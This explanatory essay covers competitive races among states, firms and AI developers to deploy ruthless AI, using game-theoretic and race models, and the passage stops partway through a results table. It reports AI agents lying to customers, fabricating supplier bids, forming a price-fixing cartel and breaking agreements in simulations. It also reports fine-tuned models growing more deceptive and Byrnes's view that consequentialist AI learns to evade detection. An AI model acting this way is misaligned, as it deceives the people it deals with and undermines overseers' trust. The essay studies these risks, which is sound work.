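# Reducing the race among states and financial firms to deploy ruthless AI

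## What ruthless AI is, and who has reason to deploy it

A ruthless AI system pursues its goal, or its owner's gain, without regard for others. It lies, breaks rules or does needless harm when that helps it succeed. Some writers call such systems "sociopathic". States and companies may deploy them despite disliking them, because an actor that restrains its AI can lose to a rival that does not. Researchers describe this kind of contest as a race, in which each side gains by being ahead and so has an incentive to put less effort into safety or restraint. Proposals for weakening that incentive range from market rules and arms agreements to a halt on the most advanced AI.

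A defence ministry buying an AI system to find and strike missile launchers can require an officer to approve every strike, or it can let the system fire alone. Launchers may move while the system waits for approval. Officials may well prefer to keep the officer, since the system will sometimes mistake a lorry for a launcher. But they worry that an enemy whose system fires without approval would destroy their forces first.

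A hedge fund, a private fund that trades for wealthy clients and institutions, can face a commercial version of the same choice. Suppose its trading agent (an AI system that places orders by itself) earns more in tests when it misleads other traders about demand by placing large orders and immediately cancelling them. The managers know that the agent does this and that regulators forbid it. They also suspect that a competitor's agent already does the same and that their fund is losing money as a result.

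### Three meanings of "sociopathic AI"

People use "ruthless AI" to mean quite different things. One is an AI that is itself callous, regardless of who owns it or what it is told to do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, describes advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists the possibility that this country has hostile aims of its own under "autonomy risks".

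An obedient AI with a callous owner is a separate danger, because the fault lies with the owner and the AI only obeys. Amodei also treats it separately. In his account, if the geniuses simply follow instructions, terrorists could use them as mercenaries. A dictator or a rogue company could also build and control the whole "country" and seize power with it.

An AI may also act ruthlessly when its owner wishes nobody harm but makes profit or victory its only measure of success. Jung and Soltes studied profit-seeking agents that refused refunds by passing off defects as normal variation, invented company policies to avoid taking goods back, and fixed prices with competitors (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Three of the agents formed a cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* covers a similar simulation by Andon Labs,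 in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 ran a vending machine business for a simulated year. It fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A simulation does not prove that the model would act this way in a real business. But Claude is a commercial assistant trained to be helpful and honest, so such conduct seems to require neither a malicious owner nor a generally callous model.

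### Would superintelligence be ruthless by default?

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all domains. Unless somebody invents new techniques, Byrnes expects such an AI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves it, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies.

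An AI that could build up a company over years, or invent a new science, would not do so by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. The first is consequentialism, in which the system has, in effect, desires about the future and searches for whatever actions fulfil them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error so that actions that earn reward become more frequent, produces consequentialist systems. The second explanation is imitation, in which a model learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does that.

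An AI system that searches for whatever works has no built-in reason to avoid harmful or dishonest means. If designers reward it for making people happy, it may score well by drugging them by force. Given a rule against lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says engineers who worked with such systems in the 2010s found them ruthless by default whenever they worked at all. Humans also pursue goals, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to program an equivalent.

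Byrnes grants that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not ruthless, which he attributes to their imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what humans have already written. In the comments under the post, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have invented new fields of science, as humans have since the Stone Age. The models would need some test of which new ideas to keep, and training against that test would weaken the human character they began with. He expects ruthless AI either way, because either language models will stall and a consequentialist design will overtake them, or developers will make language models themselves consequentialist.

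The optimist's best reply is that the human character may survive the extra training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. An AI built this way would pursue goals roughly as that character would. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. On this account, the training taught the model what sort of character writes such code. When the prompts in the training data openly asked for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear. It is hard to see why that framing would matter so much if training only installed an objective. But the same experiments also show how easily training can make the character malicious.

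Amodei likewise accuses the pessimists of assuming that an AI must pursue only one narrow goal, when real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, says this is not his view. *On the Adolescence of Technology* quotes the exchange and defends Amodei against the charge of attacking a straw man.

The evidence does not settle the matter. Marks and colleagues concede that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no humanlike character, but say they noticed no such drift in 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially. Amodei reported in January 2026 that models were starting to solve open mathematical problems. If imitation explains those results, it can achieve more than Byrnes allows, but if reinforcement learning explains them, developers have already moved some way toward what he warns about.

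Either way, this is a claim about the technology, and it would hold even if there were only one developer. Competition affects what owners choose to build and deploy, so it can produce obedient or profit-only ruthless AI even if the optimists are right about dispositions. Byrnes observes that the less pessimistic camp mostly thinks of ruthless superintelligence as the product of a competitive race to the bottom, careless programmers or bad actors. The two worries overlap if making an AI considerate takes extra work, because a race then puts whoever does that work at a disadvantage.

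### The actors and what they compete for

States compete for military power and security, which are both relative, since a better army is worth less if the neighbour's improves as much. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this in a formula: a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (the "rivalry coefficient") measures how much the rival's capability reduces the country's security. Whenever ψ is above zero, a country that pauses to make its AI safer loses security by this measure if its rival keeps advancing.

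Trading firms compete for profit and for clients' money. They include hedge funds, banks' trading desks, and firms that trade only their own capital. In short-term trading, one firm's gain is often another's loss, so relative position matters here too. Unlike the great powers, though, trading firms answer to regulators who can fine them or shut them down.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, can supply both states and financial firms. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list what a developer may win by reaching the market first: patents or trade secrets, customers who would find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They add that the advantage does not always exist, because a follower can build on the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation.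 A developer also decides what its models will refuse to do, so it can deny a ministry or a fund some choices, at least until the customer finds a less scrupulous supplier.

These contests overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports races between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states. Companies were especially likely to race among themselves when states gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

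### The prisoner's dilemma

Whether rivals can restrain themselves depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists set out such rankings in payoff tables, where a higher number is better. Suppose that two funds each choose between a restrained trading agent and a ruthless one, with Fund A's payoff first in each cell:

| | Fund B restrained | Fund B ruthless |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund A restrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
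| **Fund A ruthless** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is restrained, A gets 4 from ruthlessness and 3 from restraint. If B is ruthless, A gets 2 from ruthlessness and 1 from restraint. A therefore does better by being ruthless whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters: each does best when it alone is ruthless, next best when both are restrained, worse when both are ruthless, and worst when it alone is restrained.

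Changing the payoffs solves this game. If a regulator reliably fined a fund more than 1 point for ruthless conduct, restraint would become the better choice for each fund whatever the other did. Trust does not solve it, because Fund A would gain by cheating even if it were certain of B's restraint.

The table, however, counts only the payoffs to the two funds. If both can profit by misleading outside investors, each may prefer mutual ruthlessness to mutual restraint, and then they have no reason to agree on restraint. Game theorists call this order of preferences Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses it for the single rounds of an AI race. Two unsafe players get 2 each in a round and two safe players get 1 each, so only the risk that builds up over the whole race can make mutual safety the better deal. When the harm falls on outsiders,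 someone other than the competitors has to push for restraint.

### The trust game

The defence ministry may be in a different position. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that two states able to build superintelligence would both be better off if neither did. A race could provoke a war or produce an AI that nobody controls, and even a controlled one would hand overwhelming power to the few people in charge of it. They illustrate the resulting game with these payoffs, here with State A's first (their own table fits their description only if the state at the top comes first):

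| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and a state races only because it fears that the other will. This is called the trust game, or the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for hares when they doubt one another.

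The remedy is assurance, and Askell and colleagues give a way to calculate how much of it a state needs. Let p be the probability that B holds back. Restraint is then worth 10p to State A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. This low threshold depends heavily on the table's payoff of 0 for holding back alone. If holding back alone meant conquest, with a payoff of −70 for example, A would have to be about 90% sure that B would hold back. In the funds' prisoner's dilemma, ruthlessness is worth 1 point more than restraint at every value of p, even when a fund is certain that the other will hold back.

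Katzke and Futerman also show how fear alone can start a race. Suppose US officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider the two outcomes equally bad. If they put survival first, they will build it. Reducing the 20% chance to below 10% would reverse that decision. Verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the other is keeping it, could do this without changing the payoffs, because each side would see if the other cheated and could respond.

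Treating a prisoner's dilemma as a trust game is the more serious mistake, since inspections alone will not restrain an actor that gains by cheating even when everyone can see it. The opposite mistake does less harm because, as Askell and colleagues note, every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a trust game, while only some that solve a trust game also solve a prisoner's dilemma. They also point out that repeated dealings can bring a prisoner's dilemma closer to a trust game, because an actor that cheats can expect retaliation later.

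Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model fits the race among states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models it as a prisoner's dilemma because it treats defeat by a stronger rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a more distant one. But Katzke and Futerman argue, in effect, that an AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower would be just as dangerous to its maker.

### Lessening the pressure and eliminating it

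The pressure on an actor is the advantage it expects from deploying ruthless AI, given what it believes its rivals will do. Askell and colleagues identify five ways to reduce this pressure: more confidence that others will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from being the only one to hold back, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse outcome when everybody cheats. Eliminating the pressure means making restraint the actor's best choice even when its rival is ruthless.

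In the funds' table, a fine of half a point reduces the pressure but changes no fund's decision, while a reliable fine of 2 points removes it. Verification between the two states may be enough to make both hold back, but some pressure remains because each would still race if it saw the other racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a possible moratorium on superintelligence and describes situations that match these standards. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. In Safe Harmony, both pause regardless, because they consider losing control so harmful that racing isn't worthwhile. A shift from Preemption to Trust reduces the pressure, and a shift to Safe Harmony removes it. In a lopsided case, Subversion, the leading state finds it rational to pause but the lagging state takes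 the opportunity to race, so the pressure can disappear for one actor while its rival still feels it.

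## How a race leads actors to give up safety

A payoff table has only two choices for each side, but in practice a developer can give up safety a little at a time, for example by testing a new system for four months instead of six, and then for three when its rival does the same. Economists and political scientists have modeled where this process stops. Several of their models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013).

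### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

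Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win, but it has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

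s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader settles on a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, which matches the formula in the paper. If the leader took more care than this, the follower would cut its own safety and overtake. If the leader took less care, it would add risk for no benefit, because it wins anyway.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, but the expected value of winning that way is 0.3, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster. A smaller lead raises the risk. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of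 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower never wins in any of these cases, and the leader gives up safety only to keep the follower from overtaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team loses everything in a disaster. If each team instead keeps an amount d, the same steps give a safety level of (1 − d)Δ/e. With a lead Δ of 0.3 and an enmity e of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 if teams would lose everything and 0.3 if they would lose half. Trading firms are closer to the second case when outsiders bear most of the losses from their failures.

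### More rivals and more information

The paper also covers cases where teams know less, or where there are more of them. In its model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team can gain at most 1 point by cutting safety, so capability usually decides the race when μ is high, while cutting safety does when μ is low. As μ approaches 0, the teams abandon precautions altogether.

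If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. A small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. But the team pays for the extra danger only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. So the more teams there are, the less each has to lose by being careless. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

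| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk here is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, because they then have little reason to gamble. When each team knows only its own capabilities, the weak teams take the risks, so a dangerous win can happen only if every team is weak. Adding teams can reduce the risk in this case if μ is high, since a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When all capabilities are public, any close race is dangerous, however capable the teams. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low, as in the last row.

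In this model the slightest lead decides the race, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely. Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains little by cutting corners. In their main example, publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is lower, publishing makes the race safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and close rivals know that a small advantage will not decide the race.

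The paper gives examples of both effects from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the news that the Soviets were narrowly ahead started a race, and President Eisenhower began to treat speed as a priority. These cases show governments spending more and moving faster, but they are weaker evidence that either government knowingly accepted a higher chance of disaster.

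The atomic bomb is a closer example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller and others had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. The world war is at least as good an explanation, since it also raised enmity.

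### A larger lead is not always safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait, and how powerful a version to deploy. The most powerful version a state knows how to build is the most likely to win and also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits may learn to get the same performance more safely, but its rival may deploy first.

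A follower that is hopelessly behind doesn't take risks with safety. But a hostile follower whose inferior technology still has a decent chance of success may deploy a system it barely understands, because it has no better way to win. If it caught up, it could achieve as much with less risk. Under these conditions, a tied race is safer than one with a clear leader, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. When enmity is lower or the follower is less capable, the tied race is more dangerous.

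The draft also gives a reason for caution about safety research. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that reduced the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back, and the total risk would rise. Economists call this risk compensation. It stops being a problem once the technology is safe enough that the states would deploy it anyway. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in this model.

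### When a disaster is worse than losing

For Armstrong and colleagues, a bitter enemy's victory can be as bad as a disaster, whereas Roussel and colleagues let a disaster be far worse than any defeat. In their model of superintelligence, each of two states either pauses temporarily to make the technology safe (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85, a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins). One of the two states still wins eventually, even after a pause. They base the 15% loosely on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

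Four variables determine the outcome. The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, W, plays the role of enmity in the older model, so a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. The paper describes technological uncertainty, σ, as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its equations σ works like luck, as low decisiveness does in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

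For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When C is below about 1.6, that gain is worth a 15% risk of catastrophe, so both states race and are in Preemption. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 they are in Trust, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. The second threshold is so much higher because a state that pauses alone leaves its rival to win 82% of the time with a risky system, which only lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. Above 8.9, even that small reduction is worth the likely defeat, and the result is Safe Harmony.

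The thresholds shift when the other variables change. These values follow from the formulas in the paper's appendix:

| | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1** | C below 1.6 | Trust | C above 8.9 |
| **Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7)** | C below 0.8 | Trust | C above 5.9 |
| **More uncertainty (σ = 0.2)** | C below 0.8 | Trust | C above 2.2 |
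| **One state ahead (Δ = 0.2)** | C below 1.4 | Subversion | C above 3.6 |

In the last row, the leader is confident enough to pause once C passes 1.4, while the follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.6.

Governments act on the cost they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. Their evidence is mostly opinion polls, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes. None of it shows that a government already puts C above any of these thresholds.

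### Why firms may race at a loss

In the two-state model, a pause by one state achieves little, and it may achieve even less with more competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed, and the winning system is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

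Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss, because winning gives a firm at least a small chance of controlling the AI and coming second gives it none. The paper suggests liability as a deterrent, which would make a developer pay for the harm its system does. It argues that liability could help prevent even extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, because small and large disasters come from the same failures, so a firm that fears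 paying for the small ones has a reason to prevent both.

In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also raises the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. The model also implies that when one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too. Firms may sincerely want regulation that binds all of them, since it would relieve pressure that none can escape alone. Merging firms would reduce the number of racers, but it would also leave fewer people in control of the technology.

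### When firms might slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about races between two firms. They wrote after Amodei and other heads of AI companies had called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so safety research can keep up. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

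Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and that safety advances half as fast as capability can. If the firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow by only 5% a year. Pacing is then better for both if racing carries an average yearly risk of disaster above about 5% (the risk increases over time). But pacing may still be unstable, because either firm might do even better by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and pace when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, as in a trust game. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing, but racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

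These firms hold back because of the danger, while firms in the Chicago model knowingly race despite it. The results are compatible if an actor's restraint depends on how much it can reduce the danger by holding back. When two firms watch each other, a leader that pauses lowers the risk at once and its rival has reasons to respond, whereas one firm among many does little to lower the risk by stopping.

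This result depends on firms being able to watch each other. If firms can hide their most advanced systems until release, one that cheats can build a large lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh therefore want firms to be open about the systems they use internally. Armstrong and colleagues found openness dangerous because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a team can learn only how close the race is. When rivals can adjust over months or years, openness also lets them see whether restraint is mutual. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that verification slows the race during development but can make the final stage unstable, when one side may abandon restraint to finish first.

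### How people and language models play the race

In all these models, actors are assumed to calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which about 340 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1.0 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

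A winner that had played unsafely could lose the prize and all its other earnings. The probability of this loss was the winner's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser always kept what it had earned in the rounds. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game resembles a fund risking a large fine more closely than a state risking a shared catastrophe.

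In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Mutual safety is therefore better in the riskier versions, but a player who makes just one unsafe move against a consistently safe opponent wins the entire prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk and raises the player's expected total to about 99.

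People often chose unsafe development, and did so no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, as players tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. It comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and the effect is statistically significant only when they account for each player's first move.

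*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. In the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People's choices varied greatly from one person to another, but most of the models followed a narrow pattern. Claude Opus 5, for example, almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

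Instructions mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers described the company's executive to some models, on a scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. An owner under pressure to win could probably get a model that is cautious by default to play recklessly, at least in a game like this.

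Pham and colleagues doubt that the models fully understood the game. In their test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the number of players grew from three to five. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the prediction that adding racers increases risk.

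### Doubtful assumptions

Most of these models end with one winner and one prize. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner of an AGI race would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, a government that corrected its estimate would have less reason to race, as in the row of the table with the smaller winner's advantage. Roussel and colleagues concede that a state that comes second might keep going and build its own superintelligence. The danger to everyone would then no longer depend only on the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a race in which the loser's safety also affects the overall risk, and found it more dangerous, because each side bears the full burden of its precautions but shares the benefit.

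Trading firms compete every day without a final winner, and a firm that loses one day can win the next. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race even without a final prize, because they earn more for as long as they are ahead. But an endless contest gives rivals time to notice and respond to each other's moves, which a single decisive race may not.

Another common assumption is that safety slows progress. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the Armstrong model to firms, states that higher safety standards are costly and slow development. Waiting for an officer's approval plainly slows a missile system, but the assumption is less true of testing that stops the system from hitting the wrong target, because its owner also needs it to hit the right one. Stafford and colleagues accept that the design that gives the greatest advantage may sometimes also be the safest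 in certain respects. When it is, competition encourages safety. The models therefore apply only to precautions that reduce speed or power, and they apply to ruthless AI only if ruthlessness helps a system to win.

Treating a state as one actor is also a simplification. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer policy that pays off later. Officials and scientists may also disagree. During the Manhattan Project, Teller privately urged the government to delay so that physicists could do more calculations. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Internal disagreement can therefore slow a race or prolong it, depending on whose view of the rival prevails.

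### Levers for reducing the pressure

The models contain six factors that policy could change. Two of them, the prize and enmity, affect the same number in the equations, which is how much worse it is to lose than to win. In practice they require different measures. A windfall clause, under which a firm promises in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI, makes the prize smaller even if the competitors still dislike each other. Joint projects and shared discoveries can reduce enmity.

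| Lever | What lowers the risk | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize** | A smaller winner's advantage | Actors respond to the prize they imagine, which may be too large |
| **Enmity** | Less hostility between rivals | It never raises the risk in these models, but it may be hard to achieve |
| **Lead** | A lead so large that the follower gives up | A hostile follower that still has a chance may gamble, or may race while the leader pauses |
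| **Number of racers** | Fewer racers, through mergers or joint projects | Fewer people then control the technology |
| **Information** | Openness that lets rivals see and respond to each other's restraint | News that a decisive race is close can make both sides cut safety |
| **Perceived cost of disaster** | Better evidence of the danger, or liability for harm | It has little effect on an actor that cannot reduce the danger by holding back |

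## Whether ruthless AI wins when AI systems compete

The race models leave open whether lying and rule-breaking help an AI system win. The best-known argument that they do uses ideas from evolutionary biology.

### The selection argument

Natural selection can happen without genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents will probably meet all three, because companies will give them different goals and rules, build new agents by modifying old ones, and copy whatever works for a competitor. Ruthless AI can spread this way even if nobody wants it, much as selection has favored infanticide in lions. Males often kill a rival's cubs, which makes the mother mate sooner, so males that spare the cubs leave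 fewer descendants.

Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent, in effect, not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is useful and it is unlikely to get caught. Hendrycks therefore expects the second agent to do better in general, even if it rarely uses the extra freedom. Competitors will copy it, and developers who build considerate AI will lose ground to those who don't. This could happen quickly, because the pace of selection depends on how fast new generations appear, and a new version of an AI agent takes far less time to produce than a new generation of animals.

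A small advantage in earnings would be enough for ruthless agents to take over a market. Suppose that they start as 1% of the market, and that in each round firms copy agents in proportion to what they earn. If ruthless agents earn 5% more than the others, they become the majority after 95 rounds. If they earn 5% less, they almost disappear. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which kind of agent will win, which depends on whether scruples cost more money than they bring in.

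Hendrycks argues that ruthless agents win because they have more options. This is sound when an agent's surroundings don't react to it, but weaker when other people can choose whether to deal with it. A supplier may give credit to a buyer that never breaks its word and demand cash from one that might. A ruthless agent also has to judge correctly when cheating is safe. In the web browser market, one of Hendrycks's own examples of selection outside biology, Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it had a reputation for being slow and vulnerable to attack, so selection favoured the product that served people better. Hendrycks lists both "being useful" and "only appearing useful" as traits that could help an AI spread, but buyers who can tell the two apart will reward AI that is useful.

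He also doubts that the mechanisms that foster altruism among people will work on AI, because even selfish people depend on others, while an advanced AI eventually might not. Today's agents still need suppliers, customers and an owner who keeps them running, though a superintelligence might not.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads an AI at people's expense, which is much broader than ruthlessness. An AI that takes over somebody's job often counts as selfish, even if it never lies or breaks a rule. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and also counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret. The spread of AI through the economy is therefore some evidence for Hendrycks's claim about selfish AI, but not evidence that dishonest agents beat honest ones.

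### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition makes language models less honest. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are open-weight, meaning that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story, and another language model, playing 20 different characters, commented on both and chose between them.

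El and Zou then trained the models on these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, and the researchers discard the other. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each character thought of the two versions, which can teach the model which parts of a pitch the audience liked. Finally, GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for misconduct.

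The paper's headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% increase in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. One trained model described a watch case as "silicone" when the product description didn't include the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

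But the sales and election figures pair a gain from one training run with misconduct from another. Only the social media figures come from a single run. The gains are also not sales or votes in the ordinary sense. They show how far above 50% a trained model's win rate was when the simulated audience compared its messages with those of the untrained model. Matching each gain with the misconduct from the same run gives a less dramatic picture:

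| Model and task | Training | Win rate | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, sales** | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| **Llama, sales** | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Qwen, sales** | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
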